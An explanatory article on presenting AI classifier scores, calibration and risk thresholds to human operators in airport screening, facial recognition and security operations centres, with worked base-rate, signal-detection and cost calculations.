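# Presenting uncertainty and risk scores from AI classifiers to human operators in security systems

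## What a classifier tells an operator and what the operator must decide

Security systems use AI classifiers to sort material that people do not have time to examine closely. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to put new cases into categories. For example, it may classify bags by whether they contain a prohibited item, camera frames by whether they show a gun, faces by whether they match a wanted person's photograph, or network traffic by whether it looks like an attack. In most such systems, a person called the operator sees the classifier's output and decides how to respond. The operator may be an airport screener, a guard, a police officer or an analyst who monitors a company's computers.

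A classifier's output is never certain, so operators can err by trusting a false alert or dismissing a real one. Designers therefore have to choose what to show on the screen (a plain warning, a number, a colour, or a word such as "high") and what the operator should do in response. Those choices depend on arithmetic that people find surprisingly hard.

### From image to decision

When a cabin bag goes through an X-ray machine, the classifier computes a score from the image, say 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score ranks bags by how closely their images resemble the prohibited-item examples in the training data. An operator can read 0.71 as a 71% chance of a prohibited item only if someone has compared past scores with what the bags actually held and found that they agree. This agreement is called calibration.

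Whoever configures the system also sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, the bag at 0.71 raises an alert and the bag at 0.40 does not. The screener sees the alert, perhaps as a frame around a suspicious shape, and either lets the bag go or sends it for a secondary search, which is the only step that reveals what the bag holds. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes the secondary search at airports as usually a test for explosive traces and a search by hand.

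Someone sets the threshold for all bags in advance, and the screener later makes a decision about a particular bag while looking at its image.

Suppose a checkpoint screens 10,000 bags a day, and 10 of them hold a prohibited item. The classifier flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 3% of the 9,990 harmless bags, or about 300. Each bag has one of four outcomes.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
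| Prohibited item | 9 hits | 1 miss | 10 |
| Harmless bag | 300 false alarms | 9,690 correct rejections | 9,990 |
| Total | 309 | 9,691 | 10,000 |

The rows give the figures that vendors and testers usually quote. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 3%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

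The operator needs the proportions within each column. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real threats, here 9 of 309, or 2.9%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged bags that are harmless, here 9,690 of 9,691, or 99.99%.

The system is right about 9,699 bags, so a salesperson could truthfully call it 97% accurate. A screener could easily take that to mean that 97 alerts in 100 are real, when fewer than 3 in 100 are. A machine that never raised an alert would find nothing but would still score 99.9%, because it would be right about 9,990 bags. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), from a US forensic-science standards body, says it is incorrect to describe a face recognition system by a single accuracy figure, and asks for the rates of misses and false alarms separately.

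### Why so few alerts are real

The general rule behind the 2.9% is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alert given a threat into the chance of a threat given an alert:

P(threat | alert) = P(alert | threat) × P(threat) ÷ [P(alert | threat) × P(threat) + P(alert | harmless) × P(harmless)]

With the checkpoint's figures this is (0.90 × 0.001) ÷ (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.999) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.03087 = 0.029.

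The same calculation is easier to follow with odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a bag holds a prohibited item are 1 to 999. An alert is 30 times as common among bags with a prohibited item as among harmless ones (90% against 3%), so it multiplies the odds by 30, which gives 30 to 999, or about 1 to 33. The alert is strong evidence because it makes a prohibited item 29 times as probable, but the probability was only 0.1% to begin with, so it is still only about 2.9% after the alert.

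Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, work through a similar airport case with more favorable numbers, in which an aid flags 95% of threats and 5% of harmless bags, and 1 bag in 100 holds a threat. Even then, only 16% of alarms are real. They write that people misjudge such cases because the base rate may not be available, because people tend to neglect it when it is, and because the chance of an alarm given a threat is easy to confuse with the chance of a threat given an alarm. They add that, costs aside, the officer need only check 16 bags in every 100 alarms. That does not follow, because the 16% figure doesn't identify which 16 bags to check. An operator who gets only a plain alert has to treat all 100 bags alike or look for other information to tell them apart.

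But a system can produce mostly correct alerts even when the base rate is low. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people wanted by the police. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists an operation in Wood Green, London, on 18 March, when the cameras saw an estimated 31,360 faces and produced 22 alerts. Officers judged 20 of them (91%) correct. By that count, about 1 face in 1,570 belonged to someone on the watchlist, which makes these people rarer than prohibited items at the checkpoint. Most alerts were still correct because the false alarm rate, two in some 31,000 people or 0.006%, was nearly 500 times lower than the checkpoint's 3%. Wood Green was not an unusually favourable example, since most of the force's deployments that year recorded no false alerts.

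For the same operation, the police publish a false alert rate of 0.006%, because the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the reference for forces in England and Wales, defines the rate as a share of everyone who passes the camera. For an officer with an alert on the screen, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were false, which was 2 in 22, or 9%.

The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at some London railway stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a page by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false alarm rate per face was about a twentieth of Wood Green's, but the number of alerts doesn't show whether nobody on the watchlist walked past or the system missed those who did.

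### Sensitivity, and what the threshold can and cannot change

A system's owner who dislikes 300 false alarms a day can raise the threshold. False alarms will fall, and so will hits. To tell such a shift from a real improvement, researchers borrow a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines pick out signals from noise. Imagine the scores of all harmless bags as one bell curve and the scores of all bags with a prohibited item as a second curve further to the right. The two overlap, and the threshold is a vertical line somewhere across them. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations:

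d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. For the checkpoint, d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.03) = 1.28 − (−1.88) = 3.16. The same formula works for a machine, a person, or the two together.

Moving the line leaves the curves where they are. At the same d′ of 3.16 the checkpoint could run at any of these settings, among others:

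| Threshold | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Threats missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1% | 80% | 2 | 100 | 7.4% |
| As in the example | 3% | 90% | 1 | 300 | 2.9% |
| Lower | 10% | 97% | 0.3 | 999 | 1.0% |

The lowest setting misses about one item every three days but produces nearly a thousand needless alerts a day. Reducing both misses and needless alerts at once requires a better classifier, image or operator.

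d′ stays exactly constant only if the two bell curves have the same width, and in baggage screening their widths seem to differ. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners judge 128 X-ray images, half of them as they normally would and half under an instruction to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who flagged more bags under the instruction, the hit rate for familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Measured d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, but eye tracking gave no sign that they had searched differently. The fall is more likely to come from variation in the difficulty of prohibited items, which makes their curve wider, than from a loss of skill.

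A related measure, d_a, allows for unequal widths through a slope parameter s, the width of the harmless curve divided by that of the threat curve:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

With s at 0.6, the slope-adjusted sensitivity measure barely moved, from 2.03 to 2.08. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside d′. The difference matters in practice because, if the checkpoint's scores had a slope of 0.6, lowering the threshold to a 10% false alarm rate would bring the hit rate to about 95%, not the 97% in the table. A classifier's owner has to measure whether its scores follow that slope.

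### Four kinds of operator

Baggage screeners work fastest. In the two simulated tests by Sterchi and colleagues, their median time for a correct decision in normal working mode was about 4 to 6 seconds. The screener looks at an X-ray image and either clears the bag or sends it for a secondary search. A search soon shows whether the suspicion was right, but a cleared bag leaves with its owner, so a screener who misses a knife will normally never find out.

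Weapon-detection software searches ordinary video for the shape of a gun. The school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, runs such software on more than 7,000 cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). Trained safety staff review each alert, then either validate it and notify the police or cancel it. On one evening in October 2025, the review took about two minutes, which is long for a screener but still little time for a decision that may send armed officers to a school. When staff validate an alert, someone who reaches the scene can find out whether there was a gun. Cancelled alerts lead to no further action, so the reviewers' reading of the image normally remains the final record.

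OSAC recommends that a live facial recognition alert show the officer the face from the video, the watchlist photograph with its details, and the whole camera frame with other people's faces masked. While the person walks away, the officer compares the faces and decides whether to approach. A system that waits for a better image before raising the alert leaves the officer less time to approach.

An officer who approaches the person can confirm or refute the match. If the officer rejects the alert on sight, it is recorded as false even when the software was right, which OSAC warns can inflate the measured false alarm rate. The force also cannot count the watchlisted people who pass without an alert. To test for these misses, it can add photographs of police staff to the watchlist and have those staff walk through the crowd, so that it knows how many alerts they should have triggered. The College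 of Policing calls this a "Blue Watchlist".

In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems, alerts are far more numerous and the truth is harder to establish. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The SOC had a team of nine and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Even at 24,000 alerts a day, nine people doing nothing else for eight hours would have had about 11 seconds for each, though a router has handled some alerts automatically since 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Investigations after an attack took 53 days on average.

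An analyst sees addresses, event counts and firewall actions, and has to work out what happened. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts at a European SOC assessed six cases from their own systems. One case consisted of 15 alerts about a machine that was probing the network. The alerts would worry anyone who had not checked the inventory and found that the machine was the organisation's own vulnerability scanner. Across the six cases, the analysts reached the right verdict 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Twelve analysts at one SOC cannot represent the profession, but the gap suggests that a correct decision is weak evidence that the operator understood the alert.

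What counts as a "correct" alert depends on how the security team labels alerts. The managed SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) counts an alert as a true positive if investigating it led to an incident report, and it does not report most unsuccessful attacks to its customers. Its records of which alerts were real therefore largely reflect what its own analysts thought worth reporting.

### Likelihood, uncertainty and severity

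An operator facing an alert can benefit from knowing how likely a threat is, how certain that estimate is, and how bad the threat would be if real. One of these can easily be high while another is low, and they call for different actions.

Likelihood is the chance that the threat is present, so what counts as the threat must be defined precisely. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of their alerts as benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly matched a rule but the activity had a legitimate reason, and at least 27% as failed attacks. An alert can therefore be a near-certain detection of suspicious traffic but almost useless as evidence of a break-in. If a screen shows "95%" without naming the event it refers to, the operator may assume the wrong one.

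Uncertainty describes how far off the estimate could be. Suppose that 6 of the last 20 alerts of some type were real. The best estimate for the next one is 30%, but with so few alerts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 15% to 52%. If 600 of 2,000 had been real, the estimate would still be 30%, but the range would be only 28% to 32%. Estimates are also less certain when the input is poor, as when a laptop hides half the bag, or when the case resembles nothing in the training data. A score of 0.5 might mean that half of such bags hold a prohibited item, or that the classifier had almost no useful information. In the latter case, another X-ray from a different angle may be more useful than a search.

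Severity is the harm that would follow if the threat were real, and evidence about likelihood does not reveal it. OSAC asks that alerts clearly distinguish a missing or vulnerable person from somebody on a crime watchlist. The two matches may have the same similarity score, but the officer should approach the two people quite differently.

Risk is usually defined as likelihood multiplied by harm, so a single "risk score" tends to hide both. If a bomb counts as 100 times as harmful as a pocketknife, a bag with a 20% chance of containing a pocketknife gets the same score as a bag with a 0.2% chance of containing a bomb. It makes sense to open the first bag, but the right response to the second may be to keep everyone away from it. The product can help an operator decide which case in a queue to look at first, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. The label often does not make clear whether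 the score is such a product. A "risk score" of 80 could be the classifier's raw score, a severity rating, or some mixture, and it usually leaves out uncertainty.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes analysts who face a constant stream of weak alerts, skim them by severity, and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots, since a serious intrusion may begin with events that the tools rate as minor.

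### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can also occur when the classifier raises no alert. At the checkpoint, a screener over-relies on the classifier by clearing the one unflagged bag with a prohibited item because no alert appeared, and under-relies on it by dismissing any of the 9 correct alerts.

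These definitions judge a decision by how the case turned out, which can be unfair to the operator. Sending a flagged bag for a search that finds nothing counts as following a wrong alert. But it may still have been the right decision, because the bag had a 2.9% chance of containing a prohibited item and the search took little time. Conversely, an operator who dismissed all 309 alerts would be right in 300 cases (97%) but would let through every prohibited item the classifier had found.

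## Checking that a score can be read as a probability

An operator who sees a score of 0.90 will read it as a 90% probability. At the checkpoint, the true probability could be a hundred times lower. Comparing past scores with the results of bag searches would reveal the error. Whoever runs the system can then correct the scores and repeat the comparison on bags that were not used to make the correction.

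### Comparing scores with outcomes

The comparison needs local cases with known answers, which searches provide for flagged bags. For unflagged bags, staff would have to search a random sample, and a thousand searches would most likely find nothing, since only 1 unflagged bag in 9,691 holds a prohibited item. Planted test items help to measure the hit rate, but not how often real prohibited items turn up. In a SOC, which alerts are recorded as real depends largely on analysts' own judgement, so the comparison can only test whether the scores agree with that judgement.

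The next step is to group the cases by score and work out, for each group, the average score and the share that were real threats. The checkpoint already has three groups, its risk bands. Suppose one day's alerts had these average scores:

| Band | Alerts | Real threats | Average score | Observed rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 6 | 0.998 | 30% | 15–52% |
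| Medium | 50 | 2 | 0.977 | 4% | 1–13% |
| Low | 239 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.4% | 0.1–2% |

A reliability diagram plots each band's average score along the bottom and its observed rate up the side. If the scores were probabilities, the points would lie on the diagonal. Here all three points lie far below it, so the scores are much too high. They still rank the bags usefully, because the higher bands contain a larger share of threats.

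Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at its group's average score rather than at the middle of the group's score range, which can mislead when scores bunch at one end. The diagram should also have error bars. With only one day of data, they would be very wide, as the last column shows.

### Putting a number on the gap

The usual summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

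ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |observed rate − average score|

For the 309 alerts, this is (20 ÷ 309) × 0.698 + (50 ÷ 309) × 0.937 + (239 ÷ 309) × 0.806 = 0.82, which is terrible.

When threats are rare, however, a small ECE can hide a large error. Suppose every group's score is exactly right except the high band's, which is 3% when the true figure is 30%. The ECE is then (20 ÷ 10,000) × 0.27, or about 0.0005, even though the score is wrong tenfold for the alerts that matter most. Lane points out this weakness, and also that a classifier can get a perfect ECE by giving every case the base rate. At the checkpoint, that would mean showing 0.1% for every bag, which is useless to a screener. *TCE* (2023) reports a real example in which several algorithms had a small ECE on a severely imbalanced dataset, although a measure based on statistical tests showed that none was well calibrated.

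One common remedy is to put the same number of cases in each group. This reduces bias in the estimate, but with ten groups of 1,000 bags, the top group would mix all 309 alerts with 691 unflagged bags, so the high band could not be checked separately. Reporting each band separately and comparing its expected number of threats with the actual number is more informative. At 3%, the high band's 20 alerts would be expected to contain 0.6 threats, but they contained 6.

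### When threats are rarer than in training

Much of the gap in the table could come from how developers balance their training data. They have few images of threats and many of harmless bags, so they often train on all the threat images and only enough harmless ones to make the two groups about equal. The resulting scores suit a checkpoint where half of all bags hold a prohibited item. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting model probabilities, found that balancing the classes in this way made predictions for rare classes severely overconfident. Keeping the natural mix does not guarantee accurate probabilities either. In simulations, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that predicted probabilities became more inflated as the positive class became rarer.

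If only the mix has changed, a formula corrects the scores:

odds at the checkpoint = odds from the score × (odds of a threat at the checkpoint ÷ odds of a threat in training)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a threat were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 999 at the checkpoint, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999. The probability is 9 ÷ 1,008, or about 0.9%. The bag that scored 0.71 in the earlier example has a corrected probability of 0.24%. The formula gives 33%, 4% and 0.4% for the average scores in the table, which are close to the observed rates.

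The formula assumes that both threats and harmless cases look as they did in training. This assumption fails if the training images showed guns lying flat but real smugglers pack them among electronics, or if the harmless bags came from summer holidaymakers and it is now winter. The base rate must also be right. If it were 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.90 would correspond to a 0.09% probability of a threat.

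The scores must also have been correct for the training mix. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) tested this with simulated data in which about 0.22% of cases were positive. The formula worked perfectly for a hypothetical model whose estimates were exactly right for its training mix. For a model whose estimates were too close to 0 or 1, the formula's typical error was about 20 times that of a correction fitted to data.

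### Fitting a correction to local data

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score f into a probability:

P(threat) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(A × f + B))

The method uses labelled cases that the classifier did not train on to find the values of A and B that make the actual outcomes most probable. The resulting curve then converts new scores into probabilities. Because the method estimates only two values, it can work with fairly little data, as long as the true relationship between score and probability has roughly the same shape as the curve.

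A useful variant replaces f with its log-odds, ln(f ÷ (1 − f)). Setting A = −1 and B = ln 999 then gives exactly the base-rate correction above, so fitting A and B to data can correct for both a change in the base rate and some distortion in the scores. In the simulation by Phelps and colleagues, the version using f itself badly underestimated the probabilities of the most likely positives when the original model was perfect on its training mix, and using log-odds largely fixed this. The version using f did best when the model pushed its estimates towards 0.5.

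Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed rate falls as the score rises, until no such falls remain. Suppose the checkpoint's 50 medium alerts are split into five groups of ten, from lowest score to highest, and the two real threats are in the second and fourth groups. The observed rates are 0%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 0%. The second and third groups merge at 5%, and so do the fourth and fifth. The result is a step function, with a probability of 0% for the ten lowest-scoring alerts and 5% for the other forty.

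The example also shows the danger of too little data, because the lowest ten alerts get a probability of zero only because none of those ten bags happened to hold a threat that day. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) describes isotonic regression as flexible but prone to overfitting small samples. In the simulation with 100,000 calibration cases, about 220 of them positive, isotonic regression's typical error was more than four times that of Platt scaling on log-odds when the original model was perfect. But *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found isotonic regression better with severe imbalance and only tens of labelled examples. A checkpoint with a few weeks of data might sensibly start with Platt scaling on log-odds, then compare it with isotonic regression on bags not used to fit either method.

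Those bags should come from a later period. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a malware classifier on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. The classifier still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A test of ranking alone would have missed this change, which is one reason to monitor for drift after installation.

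### Cameras, sites and groups of people

A correction can be accurate on average across a checkpoint but wrong in every lane. Suppose the checkpoint has two lanes, each producing 10 of the 20 high-band alerts. If 5 of the 10 alerts are real in one lane and 1 of the 10 is real in the other, the combined rate is still 30%, but the correct figures for the lanes are 50% and 10%. A reliability diagram for the whole checkpoint would show no error. Lane describes a version of the diagram that splits each point into groups to reveal errors that cancel out.

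Such differences have two main causes. The base rate may differ, as when more people on a watchlist use one entrance than another. Or the images may differ, because a camera is older or faces a window. The odds formula may be enough to correct for a different base rate. But if the images differ, the same score means something different at each camera, so each may need its own curve. The same problem arises in face recognition if strangers from a group with few training photographs tend to get higher similarity scores. An officer who sees "80%" would then be misled more often about people from that group.

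Published calibration measurements for individual cameras, sites or groups are hard to find for security systems, so a buyer will probably have to make their own. For comparison, in malware detection, one of Canale's classifiers used at a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with software tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with tools absent from that data.

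Fitting separate calibration curves takes far more data, especially for small groups. A practical compromise is to fit one curve to all the data and let each site shift it up or down, which adds only one number to estimate per site. Good calibration in every group does not make false alarm rates equal, because a group with a higher base rate tends to get higher scores, and its harmless members can be flagged more often.

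### Ambiguous evidence and unfamiliar input

A classifier may be uncertain because its input is ambiguous. For example, a blurred image may be compatible with either a knife or a comb, and a sharper image might settle which it is, but more training would not. A classifier may also be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, as when an object never appeared in training, even if the image is clear. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and notes that standard calibration measures do not distinguish between them.

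Unfamiliar images can get extreme scores, even though ambiguous ones often get middling scores. A typical classifier divides 100% among the categories it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". It learns boundaries between those categories, and an unfamiliar input can fall far on the wrong side of one. Canale's classifier gave 18% of the harmless files built with unfamiliar tools a malware score above 0.999. It had apparently learned to recognise the tools. Correcting its scores with older files could not have revealed this, because those files were built with familiar tools.

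One way to detect unfamiliar input is to use an ensemble, a group of classifiers trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Five members might all give a blurred object scores near 0.5. They might give something new scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.2, because nothing in training made their scores agree on such cases. The average is about 0.5 both times, but the spread distinguishes the two cases. Members that share a flaw in their training data can still all be wrong in the same way. Combining models that use different features helps. In Canale's tests, a second malware classifier that used the files' structure rather than their raw bytes remained accurate on files from the unfamiliar tools.

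An out-of-distribution check tests directly whether a case resembles the training data. It might convert each image into a list of numbers describing its features, measure the distance to the nearest training images, and mark a bag as unfamiliar if that distance is greater than for 99% of ordinary bags. This too can fail if the features don't capture what is new about the object. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues, describes another approach, which trains classifiers on outside images as well as the known categories so that they give lower confidence to things that belong to neither.

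Some displays described as showing uncertainty do none of this. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) simulates a triage screen that labels an alert "high uncertainty" when its calibrated probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. The label can catch ambiguous alerts, but a new kind of attack given a probability of 0.01 would be labeled "low uncertainty". At the checkpoint, the "high uncertainty" label would seldom appear, because even bags in the high band average only 30%.

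### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single best label with a set of labels, such as "harmless or knife", that is guaranteed to contain the true label in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the common version, which works with any classifier.

Suppose the target is 90% and there are 999 labelled bags that the classifier did not train on. For each bag, the method subtracts the classifier's score for the correct label from 1. It then sorts the 999 results from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, say 0.80. For a new bag, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.20, because 1 minus that score is at most 0.80. If the scores are 0.55 for harmless, 0.38 for knife and 0.07 for gun, the set is "harmless or knife".

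The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which roughly means that the new bag could have come anywhere in the sequence of labelled bags. Its result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900. A new smuggling method or a new scanner breaks the assumption.

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over bags and over the possible samples of labelled bags. Coverage can be nearly 100% for easy bags and far lower for difficult ones. Hullman and colleagues warn that some applied papers wrongly present the guarantee as applying to an individual case. The average is an especially weak guarantee when threats are rare. If every set at the checkpoint contained only "harmless", coverage would be 99.9%, but the set would be wrong for every bag that held a prohibited item.

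The system's operator can instead calculate a separate cutoff using only bags with real threats, so that the guarantee applies to threats as a class. But 99% coverage then requires at least 99 labelled threats, which would take about ten days to collect at the checkpoint even if staff found every one. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by putting every label in every set. A set also doesn't show which of its labels is more likely, which matters for experiments on how people use these sets.

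### How well language models state their confidence

Some security teams now have language models read alerts and give a verdict with a confidence, such as "benign, 0.9". The model generates this number as text, and it can differ from the probability that the model assigns internally to the word "benign". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either number can be well calibrated while the other is not. They reviewed nine recent model reports from vendors, and none gave any calibration results.

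Calibration measurements from security work are mostly discouraging. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, asked three language models to classify 1,500 emails as phishing or legitimate and found an ECE of 0.16 to 0.22. They ran the test only once, using summary fields instead of full messages and almost equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. Phishing is much rarer in an ordinary inbox, so a "phishing" label given with the same confidence would probably be right less often there. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found an ECE of roughly 0.25 to 0.48 when three models stated how confident they were that code was secure.

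In Canale's simulated SOC, small models trained to triage alerts output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every training example used that value. A safety rule allowed a model to close an alert only at 0.9 or above, so the confidence requirement never prevented a model from closing an alert.

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike trained a model to reason in writing before labelling real alerts from a large SOC as malicious or benign. By the time the model produced a label, the reasoning already pointed to one, so the probability it gave that label was close to 100% whether the label was right or wrong. The team trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and estimate the chance that the label was correct. On one set of alerts, they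 chose a cutoff for this estimate so that 98% of the "benign" verdicts above it were correct. On the following week's alerts, only 90.8% were correct, so a SOC that automatically closed the alerts above the cutoff would have been wrong about 1 in 11 of them, instead of the intended 1 in 50.

Results from other fields vary considerably between models. In a question-answering test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models within a generation did better, but newer models did not always do better than older ones.

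The evidence on written reasoning conflicts. *ConfidenceBench* found that more reasoning broadly went with better results in the GPT-5 family. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tested models on alerts from astronomical surveys, found that reasoning made Claude Opus 4.7 more accurate but also equally confident on easy and difficult alerts. Different measures may partly explain the conflict. *ConfidenceBench* used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). This score can improve because a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence becomes less useful for finding the wrong ones.

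A SOC can treat a model's stated confidence like any other raw score and check it against the SOC's own past alerts. If the stated confidence is 98% but the model is right 82% of the time, a fitted correction can lower the number. If the stated confidence is 90% for every alert, the correction can make the average right, but analysts still cannot tell which verdicts need a second look.

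## Setting thresholds and risk bands to fit costs and staff

A screener can't decide whether to open a bag from a calibrated probability alone. The threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and, in practice, on how many staff are available to handle the alerts. For example, a 4% chance of a prohibited item is enough to justify a five-minute search, but not closing the terminal.

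### From costs to a threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, here a needless search, and C_FN the cost of a miss. Suppose a bag holds a prohibited item with probability p. A search wastes effort only if the bag is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing the bag does harm only if it holds an item, so the expected cost of clearing is p × C_FN. Searching is the cheaper choice when

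p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to p ≥ t*, where

t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold t* depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless search. If the two are equally bad, t* is 50%. If a miss is as bad as 200 needless searches, t* is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. At that threshold, the checkpoint's high band (30%) and medium band (4%) clearly merit a search. The low band (0.4%) is just below the threshold, so it merits a less burdensome check, such as a second look at the image.

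The band's estimated rate is only just below the threshold, and the plausible range for its true rate, 0.1% to 2%, extends to both sides. It helps to reverse the calculation and work out how bad a miss would have to be to justify searching a whole band.

| Band | Real threats to harmless bags | A search pays if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 to 14 | 2.3 needless searches |
| Medium | 2 to 48 | 24 needless searches |
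| Low | 1 to 238 | 238 needless searches |
| No alert | 1 to 9,690 | 9,690 needless searches |

Anyone who thinks a miss is worth between 24 and 238 searches should treat the bands in the same way. Two managers who say 50 and 200 therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, but two who say 200 and 300 disagree about what to do with 239 bags a day.

A band also averages over unlike cases. With the earlier base-rate correction, a probability of 0.5% corresponds to a raw score of about 0.83. The low band's average score was 0.81, so it probably contains bags above and below that score. Lowering the band's top edge to 0.83 would fix this. In general, a boundary between bands is useful only where the right response changes.

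The formula holds only if every search finds any prohibited item present and every miss is equally bad. If a hand search finds 80% of prohibited items, it prevents only 80% of the harm, and t* rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Misses are not equally bad when the list of prohibited items runs from pocketknives to bombs. If missing a bomb were as bad as 100,000 needless searches, the threshold for bombs would be 0.001%. A classifier that gives separate probabilities for knives and explosives can have a separate threshold for each.

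### Adding staff time

Suppose a search takes 5 minutes. Searching all 309 flagged bags then takes 1,545 minutes, or nearly 26 hours. Searching only the 70 bags in the high and medium bands takes 350 minutes, and re-examining the images of the other 239 bags for half a minute each takes about 120 more. One person could just about do those 470 minutes of work in a shift.

That figure assumes that the quick look always gives the right answer. More realistically, it might catch 80% of the prohibited items and send 10% of the harmless bags for a search. The extra 24 searches would bring the total to about 590 minutes, and the checkpoint would miss one prohibited item in the low band every five days. If a half-minute look counts as a tenth of a search and a miss counts as 200 searches, the low band's total is equivalent to 88 searches a day, compared with 238 if staff search every bag and 200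 if they clear every bag unexamined. With the same false alarm rate, the quick look would be better than clearing every bag unexamined as long as it caught at least about a quarter of the prohibited items.

A screener's review of low-band images may not catch even a quarter of the real threats in them. These threats score low because their images look less like known threats, and the screener sees the same image that produced the low score. An X-ray from another angle adds information, but looking at the same image again may not. Staff can measure the catch rate by planting test items that score in the low band.

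Daily averages also understate the staff needed at busy times. If a quarter of the alerts come within two hours, searching all of them takes 386 minutes of work, which requires four people. Using the bands reduces this to about 117 minutes. That would keep one person busy almost the whole time, so it would be sensible to roster two.

When staff are short, the number of searches they can do determines the threshold, regardless of the formula's result. With 200 minutes for searches, the checkpoint can open 40 bags: all 20 in the high band and 20 of the 50 in the medium band. Leaving the other 30 unopened makes sense only if a miss is less bad than about 24 searches. Managers who have said a miss is as bad as 200 searches need to find more staff or acknowledge that they are using a lower figure.

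### Who should set the costs

The organisation accountable for both missed threats and needless searches should decide how many needless searches to accept to prevent one miss. It should record its reasons and consult the people it will search. The supplier has no special authority over this decision because it is not a technical one. Screeners should not make it either, because they face the angry queue but rarely learn of a miss.

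Pressure to change a threshold can come from only one side, as it did with police in the UK. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes a system that searches a photograph database for possible matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the system's threshold, which significantly reduced bias but also cut the share of searches that gave a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The people most exposed to a false match presumably did not know that the threshold was under discussion.

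### A simulated test of the formula

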